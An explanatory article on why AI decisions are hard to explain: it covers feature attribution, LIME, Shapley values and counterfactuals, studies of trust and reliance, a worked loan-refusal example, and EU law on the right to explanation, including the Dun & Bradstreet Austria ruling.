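# Why AI systems' reasoning is hard to explain to people, and how far their trust depends on it

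## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and what trust in it means

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that develops explanation methods, which are procedures for telling people why an AI model gave a particular output. Someone may want an explanation when a bank uses a model to score loan applications, a hospital uses one to read X-rays, or a person asks an everyday question of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have proposed many of these methods. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers on explainable AI from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users.

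### Why a trained model has no list of reasons

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, where a customer can tip the driver because a person programmed that in. If a bank's program refused every applicant with an income below 20,000 pounds, the reason for a refusal would be a line of code that an employee could read out.

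Nobody writes such lines for a trained model. Developers choose a training procedure and supply examples, in the bank's case past loans and whether the customers repaid them. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs fit the examples. Large models have billions of weights, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web too dense for people to read easily. The model receives a new application as a row of numbers, which it multiplies and adds through successive layers of weights to produce a score. It never looks up a rule such as "income too low". Income affects the score, but by an amount that depends on everything else in the application.

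Some models, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree, are simple enough to read directly, and Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer them where they work well enough. No readable design exists yet for language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a language model takes in words, turns them into long lists of numbers called activations, and produces words.

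Specialists can read parts of a model's computation. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights set to zero, which leaves each artificial neuron with only a few dozen connections, and then looked for the parts responsible for single behaviours. One behaviour was choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code, where it has to match the opening mark. The researchers traced this to two neurons and a few other components, which still did the task after the rest of the model was removed. That is about as complete as an explanation gets, but it covers only one simple behaviour.

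Anthropic designed its method to produce readable explanations instead. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The paragraphs are easy to read but sometimes false. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards accurate descriptions of the model's workings, though they found that the paragraphs became more informative during training.

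Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term attempt to fully understand the mechanisms of its models towards work that could help with safety sooner. Cammarata is more hopeful, and says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that specialists can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If so, engineers gain a great deal, but a refused loan applicant gains less, because somebody would still have to find the few facts that matter to her among thousands of neurons and put them into words. So unless the model itself is readable, an explanation has to be produced separately from the decision, and it can be wrong even when the decision is right.

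### The forms an explanation can take

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. For the refused loan, it might assign minus 30 points to a short credit history, minus 12 to low income, and plus 8 to five years in the same job. Methods differ in how they divide the points. A well-known one uses the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 70% had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques for it.

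A heat map, or saliency map, applies the same idea to images by colouring the regions that most affected the output. On a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia, a red patch might cover the lower part of one lung. Researchers make similar maps for text by shading the words.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the applicant would have got the loan if her income had been 3,000 pounds higher. This gives her a threshold, which the attribution does not, but it leaves out everything else that counted for or against her.

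Another approach is to show similar past cases. A system that assesses moles might show a doctor the three most similar moles on record, with the biopsy result for each. Data attribution, a related technique, looks for the training examples that most influenced the output, which may not be the ones a person would find most similar to the current case.

An explanation can describe a case in concepts its reader already uses. A skin doctor, for example, would see "irregular border, several colours" instead of a shaded photograph. The hard part is matching those words to something in the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that the literature has never settled what counts as a concept.

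Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before or with its answer. In an example from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It writes that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's roughly 440 million people, calculates that this is 48%, and concludes that the answer is no. Kim and colleagues point out that such text gives reasons to believe the answer, which may differ from whatever led the model to produce it.

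### Faithful, plausible, actionable

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on the distinction because many papers had blurred it. They illustrated the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. An unconvincing explanation would have done less harm. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also does not depend on whether the model was right.

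Results from Kim and colleagues support this. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers, half of them wrong by design, and asked how well each response justified its answer. On a seven-point scale, responses with an explanation scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Responses without one scored below 3 in both cases.

For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human opinion out of any test of faithfulness. A person who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They describe tests that use the model itself. In one, the researcher deletes the words that a heat map marks as most important and runs the model again; if the output stays the same, the map is suspect. In another, the researcher takes two models that make identical decisions and checks whether an explanation method gives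 the same explanations for both. Researchers dispute the assumptions behind both tests, and a method can pass one and fail the other. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input.

An explanation is actionable if it lets its reader do something useful, such as correct an error, contest a decision or change an outcome. A faithful explanation isn't always actionable. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" may be true of the model, but it doesn't help the applicant get a loan. A heat map may correctly mark a lump on a breast scan that the radiologist had already found, without helping her diagnose it or decide what to do next.

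An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighted text played no part in the model's output. So better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Whether faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Somebody checking a fact about Brazil doesn't need a faithful explanation as long as the population figures are correct, but an applicant does, because she may otherwise spend a year repairing the wrong part of her finances.

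### Who is asking

Four kinds of people ask for explanations: the developer who builds the model, the professional who uses it at work, the person the decision affects, and the regulator. Suppose the bank's model has lowered an applicant's score because of her postcode. The developer wants to know whether the postcode is standing in for something else in the training data, and can retrain the model if it is. The loan officer, who can't retrain the model, wants to know whether it failed to account for a fact in the file, such as that a gap in employment was parental leave. The applicant wants to know what to change or dispute. The regulator wants to know whether postcodes lower the scores of one ethnic group across thousands of applications, and a single refusal provides little evidence of that.

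"Postcode, minus 14 points" is a good start for the developer, but it tells the applicant only that her postcode counted against her. A fuller technical report would suit the regulator but would be too long for the loan officer, who has perhaps ten minutes for each file. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 44% named the difficulty of explaining results to end users as an obstacle, and the same share did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 9% gave compliance with regulations as a goal, while 59% wanted to increase trust.

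Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, concludes that anyone proposing a new explanation method should name a decision it will improve. The argument is that a feature attribution is worth nothing to a perfectly rational reader who has the whole case file and knows how such cases tend to turn out. The method calculates the attribution from the file and the prediction, so it adds no fact about the world. It can help only real people, who overlook things in files, and how much it helps depends on what they overlook and what they have to decide. An estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct is different because it gives the reader direct information about what is in doubt.

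### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, measured by whether they follow it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people can rely on a system without trusting it, as when an employee has to use a system they distrust. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. To find out what an explanation contributes, experimenters compare predictions that come with explanations to AI-only support, in which people see only the model's prediction.

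In a hypothetical example, an AI chooses between two options in each case, such as approve or refuse, and is right in 80 cases out of 100.

| | AI-only support | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| User follows right advice (80 cases) | 76 | 79 |
| User rejects right advice | 4 | 1 |
| User follows wrong advice (20 cases) | 14 | 18 |
| User rejects wrong advice | 6 | 2 |
| User agrees with the AI | 90 | 97 |
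| User decides correctly | 82 | 81 |

With only two choices, a user who rejects wrong advice picks the right answer. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of times the user follows right advice plus the number of times they reject wrong advice, which is 76 + 6 = 82 without explanations and 79 + 2 = 81 with them. With explanations, the user agrees with the AI in seven more cases but makes one fewer correct decision. The explanations might well look like a success in a questionnaire. A user who followed the AI blindly would be right 80 times, so the user's own judgement adds two correct decisions without explanations and only one with them.

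In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the user follows a share *f* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, then accuracy is *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*). For an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations lower accuracy if they raise *w* by more than four times as much as *f*. In the example, *f* rises from 95% to 98.75%, and *w* rises more than five times as much, from 70% to 90%.

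In real experiments, explanations clearly raise agreement with the model, but accuracy does not necessarily fall. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Half the model's answers were right, so the larger rise in agreement with right answers raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%. Participants also became more confident in their final answers when the model had misled them. Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong, so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the model's answers.

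The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the invented case. Its 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Wrong advice made up only a quarter of the trials, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. The most accurate of the four groups decided correctly 66.9% of the time, whereas accepting all the advice would have given 75%. When an AI is right more than half the time, accuracy rises if people follow its right and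 its wrong advice more often by the same number of percentage points, even if they get no better at telling the two apart. A study therefore has to report separately how people treated right and wrong advice.

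## One loan refusal explained by several methods

An invented scoring model, small enough to check by hand, starts every applicant at 700 points and requires 600 for a loan. It subtracts 60 points for high debt, 40 for late payments and 50 for a young account. It subtracts another 80 if an applicant has both high debt and late payments, because past customers with both problems defaulted especially often. One applicant has all three problems, so she scores 470 and the bank refuses her.

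Each fault is either present or absent, which makes eight possible files.

| Faults in the file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | Lend |
| High debt | 640 | Lend |
| Late payments | 660 | Lend |
| Young account | 650 | Lend |
| High debt, late payments | 520 | Refuse |
| High debt, young account | 590 | Refuse |
| Late payments, young account | 610 | Lend |
| All three | 470 | Refuse |

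Because the model uses only eight such features, anyone can compare an explanation with the model's output for every possible file. With 20 features, there would be more than a million possible files, and an explanation method would have to work from a sample.

### Dividing up the lost points

The applicant has lost 230 points. One way to explain the loss is to add each fault separately to a clean file. Debt then lowers the score by 60 points, the young account by 50 and late payments by 40. Another way is to remove each fault separately from her actual file. Removing the debt raises the score by 140 points, because it also removes the joint penalty for debt and late payments. Removing the late payments raises it by 120 for the same reason, and an older account would raise it by 50.

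Debt comes first in both calculations. But if a letter had room for only two reasons, the second would be the young account under the first calculation and late payments under the other. Both calculations are correct, but neither adds up to 230. The first comes to 150 because it leaves out the joint penalty, and the other comes to 310 because it counts the penalty twice.

The Shapley value, which averages over every order of adding the faults, gets the total right.

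| Order in which the faults enter | Debt | Late payments | Young account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, late payments, young account | 60 | 120 | 50 |
| Debt, young account, late payments | 60 | 120 | 50 |
| Late payments, debt, young account | 140 | 40 | 50 |
| Late payments, young account, debt | 140 | 40 | 50 |
| Young account, debt, late payments | 60 | 120 | 50 |
| Young account, late payments, debt | 140 | 40 | 50 |
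| **Average** | **100** | **80** | **50** |

Whichever of debt and late payments enters later takes the whole joint penalty. Each does so in half of the orders, so each ends up with 40 of the 80 points. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the standard formula, which reaches the same averages without listing the orders:

Shapley value of *i* = sum over all groups *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

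Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i* (including the empty group), and *v*(*S*) is the number of points lost when only the faults in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the number of points *i* adds to *S*. Debt adds 60 points to the empty group (weight 1/3), 140 to late payments alone (1/6), 60 to the young account alone (1/6), and 140 to the two together (1/3). The weighted sum is 100.

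Splitting a joint penalty equally between two faults can hide the correction that would lower an applicant's risk most. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed using a version of the Shapley value to choose the reasons given in refusal letters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) test the idea on an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 units equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons would leave both out. Correcting either one would remove all 4 units, more than any other single correction. If the bank's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the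 letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking faults by how much removing each one would help also has a flaw. Suppose either of two faults triggers a penalty, and both are present. Removing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any blame. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule and ask lenders to justify whichever rule they use.

### Imitating the model near one file

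LIME, the other widely used method of feature attribution, builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It first makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs each through the bank's model. It then looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, that comes close to the bank's scores, and it counts errors on copies similar to her file more heavily than errors on distant ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that LIME minimises as:

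sum over the copies *x′* of π(*x′*) × [ *f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*) ]² + Ω(*g*)

The bank's model is *f*, the simple formula is *g*, and π(*x′*) measures how close a copy is to the original. Ω(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the number of features in the formula. The explanation consists of the weights in *g*.

The eight files can serve as LIME's copies of the refused applicant's file. If we divide a file's weight by three for each of her faults it lacks, and leave out the penalty on the number of features, the best formula is 745 − 120 for debt − 100 for late payments − 50 for the young account. It gives her 475 points, close to the true 470, but it gives a clean file 745 instead of 700. That larger error has little effect on the fit because the clean file is the least like hers and so has the lowest weight.

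If all eight files counted equally, LIME's figures would be 100, 80 and 50, the same as the Shapley values. If nearly all the weight lay on her own file and its closest neighbours, they would approach 140, 120 and 50. So the blame LIME puts on debt depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance from her file, which the developer has to choose. SHAP, the best-known software for estimating Shapley values, can fit the same kind of formula, but with weights fixed by game theory. LIME's results also depend on which copies it happens to draw. In the tests reported in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's figures for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

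### Choosing whom to compare her with

The Shapley calculation compared the applicant with someone with a clean file. The bank could instead compare her with a customer it accepted despite high debt, who scored 640. The two differ only in her late payments, which account for 120 points of the gap, and her young account, which accounts for the other 50. Debt, the main reason until now, explains none of this gap. If the bank compares her with a different accepted customer, who has late payments and a young account and scored 610, she falls short by 140 points, all because of debt.

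| Calculation | Debt | Late payments | Young account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each fault alone to a clean file | 60 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Remove each fault alone from her file | 140 | 120 | 50 | 310 |
| Shapley value, against a clean file | 100 | 80 | 50 | 230 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 120 | 100 | 50 | 270 |
| Shapley value, against an accepted customer with high debt | 0 | 120 | 50 | 170 |

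Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this choice matters in simulated credit records. They compared refused applicants with people who had only just passed, using either a broad sample of that group or the members most similar to each applicant. Switching between the two changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. The model's mistakes had a smaller effect. In a separate check, replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulated data changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

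In one extreme case they picked out, the applicant had recently missed payments and was using 53% of her available credit. Compared with the broad sample, whose members used just as much of their credit, her missed payments explained the whole gap. The most similar accepted applicants had all missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so her credit use became the main reason. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparison with people close to the pass mark, because a refused applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. That rules out comparing her with an ideal customer, but it does not show which people near the pass mark to use.

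### Finding what would have changed the decision

She needs another 130 points. A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change to her file that would raise her score to at least 600. The search finds two ways to get the loan. She could lower her debt, which would bring her score to 610, or she could clear her late payments and have an older account, which together would bring it to 640. Neither of those last two changes is enough alone, since clearing the late payments would bring her only to 590 and an older account only to 520.

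A real file contains amounts as well as yes-or-no faults, so the search has to measure the size of a change. It looks for the file *x′* closest to her file *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is at least 600. Someone has to decide how many months of account age count as much as 1,000 pounds of debt, and has to exclude changes she cannot make, such as erasing a late payment that really happened. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) describes the usual measures of quality, including the share of suggestions that would change the decision, their distance from the original file, and the number of features the person would have to change.

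The attributions would have misled her. If she read the Shapley value of 100 as the gain from lowering her debt, she would expect a score of 570 and wrongly conclude that lowering it was not enough. LIME's 120 would lead to the same mistake, with an expected score of 590. Late payments account for more of the refusal than the young account does in four of the five calculations, yet clearing them would not get her the loan.

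The counterfactual "lower your debt" is also incomplete, because it gives her no reason to check whether the late payments on her file are really hers, although deleting them would raise her score by 120 points. It also assumes that the rest of her file and the bank's model will stay the same while she pays down the debt. An applicant needs the threshold if she wants to qualify next year, and the list of faults if she suspects an error.

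### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the clash between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

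The researchers then ran six attribution methods on several kinds of data, including the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The methods disagreed more about these records, which have 20 features each, than about criminal-justice records with seven, possibly because there are more ways to rank 20 features.

In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP most often. A third of the answers cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and almost as many cited a match with the participant's own intuition, which tests plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

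More recent work has found the same pattern in lending data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features in a credit model, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most such conflicts are to be expected because the methods calculate different quantities. It advises first checking that both methods explain the same output against the same reference. The loan example supports this, since every row of the comparison is calculated correctly, but the loan officer still has to choose one explanation for the letter to the applicant.

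Some instability remains even with a single method. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept their places, but those in the middle moved. That is a problem for refusal letters, because the second and third reasons they give may well come from the middle of the ranking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. The bank would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, though two methods can agree on an explanation that is wrong.

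Researchers who use these methods rarely check the explanations. Mainali and Weber reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied an AI model to a practical task, used an explanation method and called the result explainable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers never evaluated the explanations.

Disagreement between methods troubles some users less than this might suggest. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviewers presented a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, two methods each listed three factors behind the same correct alert. The first method's main factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method's list omitted that sign. For another patient, both lists included the right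 sign but ranked it differently.

Few of the clinicians minded, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and a senior doctor remarked that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own reasoning, so explanations did affect their trust, but partly by seeming plausible. The interviews were about a prototype whose alerts were all correct, so they do not show how the same clinicians would treat a false alert with convincing reasons. A nurse with two conflicting lists can also check the patient, whereas the loan applicant has only the letter to go on.

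### What an attribution can miss or hide

A correctly calculated attribution may not show an applicant what to do next. Suppose the applicant's account is 10 months old, the bank compares it with one that is 60 months old, and the difference lowers her score by 50 points. In one model, the score rises by a point for each month of age. In another, it stays flat until the account is 24 months old and then jumps by 50. Both models give the same attribution, but waiting six months would raise her score by six points under the first and not at all under the second.

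Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, whenever the features do not interact, each gets the attribution it would get in a model of its own. Under any such method, a sufficiently flexible model can combine any attribution to a feature with any response to small changes in that feature. Someone who knows only the attribution may therefore do no better than guess whether raising the feature would help. This happens because the model's behaviour near the distant reference file affects the attribution but not the response to a small change.

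The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions do give the right answer for a model that only adds up its features. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering a feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no better on the images.

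They propose changing the feature and running the model again, as the counterfactual search does. For a question about ten features, they calculated that roughly 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases in which the model reacts to a small change, without false alarms. A bank can do this more easily than an applicant, who usually cannot run the model.

Developers can also manipulate attributions to hide how a model decides. Slack and colleagues built models that decided entirely by race or gender on real records, yet SHAP and LIME attributed the decisions to harmless features. Both methods test a model on artificial records, which often look unlike real ones, and a dishonest developer can exploit the difference. Later papers such as *SHLIME* (2025) examine defences. A regulator who suspects discrimination would do better to compare the model's decisions on real applications than to read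 its explanations.

### Using a model simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. The reason, according to Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, is that a readable model is its own exact explanation.

The invented bank model is easy to read because it has only four penalties. If the applicant had them, she could work out every figure in this example herself, and nobody could hide a rule about race behind a harmless explanation. Yet the methods still disagreed about her second reason. People can check whether an explanation of a readable model is faithful, but a bank that sends only two reasons still has to choose which two.

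The bank could remove the disagreement by dropping the joint penalty. Each fault would then lower the score by the same amount in every file, and adding, removing, averaging and LIME would all give the same figures. But an applicant with high debt and late payments would score 600 instead of 520 and get a loan, although such customers default especially often. The bank could raise the other penalties to compensate, but it would then refuse safer people. The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore depends on how strongly the features interact in the real data, and the published comparisons differ widely.

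On the German loan records, using a simple model lost almost no accuracy. Krishna and colleagues trained four models and tested them on 200 applicants. Logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum behind traditional scorecards, was right 74% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 75%, a neural network 70% and boosted trees 69%. With so few test cases, a gap of one percentage point amounts to two people. None of these results is impressive, because about 70% of the applicants in the data were good customers and a bank that lent to everybody would have been right about as often.

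*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a much larger test from medicine. On a test set of 88,413 people from a heart-disease survey, a readable model that adds up separate contributions from the features scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best alternative. Billa and colleagues also cite a comparison in which Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability.

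Other results show a readable model performing worse than an opaque one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a score of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a readable one. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so out of 1,000 such pairs the opaque model put 17 more in the right order. The paper tends to favour keeping the opaque model and explaining it, because predictors built from the explanations lost little accuracy. But that result covers whole datasets, and an explanation method that does well on average can still give one applicant the wrong reason.

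The largest losses come from the simplest models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and opaque models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the boosted-tree model XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A newer design that the paper classes as fully interpretable scored 0.955 on the second dataset, which suggests that much of the loss came from using logistic regression.

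These results support Rudin's position as a starting point for lenders. In the one comparison on loan records, readable models lost almost no accuracy, and newer ones have closed much of the gap elsewhere. Billa and colleagues tested readable models on 79 classification datasets and found no reliable way to predict which would do best, so a bank would have to try several on its own past loans. If an opaque model still predicted default clearly better, the bank could weigh the measured gain in accuracy against sending letters whose reasons depend on the explanation method it picked.

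## A customer's right to know why a credit check failed her

When a company's model refuses someone, the law decides how much of the explanation that person can demand, whatever method the company uses to work it out. In Europe, the leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The company had bought the check from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm.

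CK wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone.

### The dispute in Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which settled what those words mean, also recounts the earlier proceedings. CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her the information. The firm challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to tell her more. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

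In October 2019 the court ruled in CK's favour. It found that she could not tell from this statement how the firm had arrived at her score, and that the firm had not properly justified withholding the rest. The decision became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since losing the case.

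CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert said it would include the personal data the firm had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each item, and the bands within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

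She had good reason to check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court pointed out that if customers could not verify an explanation, any company could send a false one. In February 2022 it referred the case to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

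The Court of Justice paused the case while it decided one about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone company had refused the contract. A scoring firm could therefore argue that it had made no decision and owed no explanation. The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 removed most of that argument. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a score now counts as a decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it when choosing whether to offer a contract.

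### What the company has to tell her

The Court ruled in CK's case on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment she had been trying to enforce. It held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. Scholars had disagreed about this for years. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that the regulation contained such a right, and Wachter and colleagues replied that year that it did not.

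A company must explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a customer's data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. The company has this duty even if its model is complicated.

Sending CK the formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court rejected a full description of every step in the calculation for the same reason. A vague summary such as "equal weighting" was not enough either, because it gave her nothing to dispute. The Court reasoned that people need an explanation mainly so they can contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it.

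The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the result as well as of the general mechanism. Some national courts had asked for less. Górski describes a ruling by the Amsterdam appeal court that a company had to disclose only the general weights its model used across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual, because income might carry half the weight in the model as a whole while a poor credit history decided her case.

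The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not make this form of explanation compulsory, and it left the Vienna court to judge whether such a statement would be clear enough in CK's case.

The Court requires explanations to describe what the company "actually applied" and to help the person contest the decision. Researchers call such explanations faithful and actionable. The Court applied the first requirement to the contradiction in CK's file. If the firm had really produced two different results, it had to explain how it had reached the bad one, and could not rely on its account of the good one.

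The Court was more cautious about letting CK verify the explanation herself. She can demand the personal data the firm holds about her, including the credit profile it produced, and check whether the data are correct. But the ruling does not entitle her to the list of other people's scores that the expert had proposed, so she may need a regulator or a judge to check the calculation itself.

### When the method is a trade secret

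A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must hand that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know and decides how much she sees. The same procedure applies when the explanation contains other people's personal data. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

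Consumers gained less from this ruling than it might appear. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, points out that people in most EU countries could already see the data in their credit reports. The agencies kept secret how they weighed those data. If an agency claims secrecy, a consumer still cannot demand that information directly, but the ruling does mean that someone outside the agency decides whether she gets it.

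The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the case went back to Vienna. The judges there must decide what Dun & Bradstreet has to send CK. The Court's interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same question.

### Newer European rights

Loan applicants in the EU have had a second right since 20 November 2026, when a new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a check of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the decision. Górski notes that this threshold is lower than the GDPR's, under which the decision must be based solely on automated processing. A bank therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an employee approve each refusal. But the directive does not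 cover ordinary contracts for continuing services, which customers pay for as they use them, so someone refused a plain phone contract still depends on the GDPR.

The third right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education and credit assessment. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

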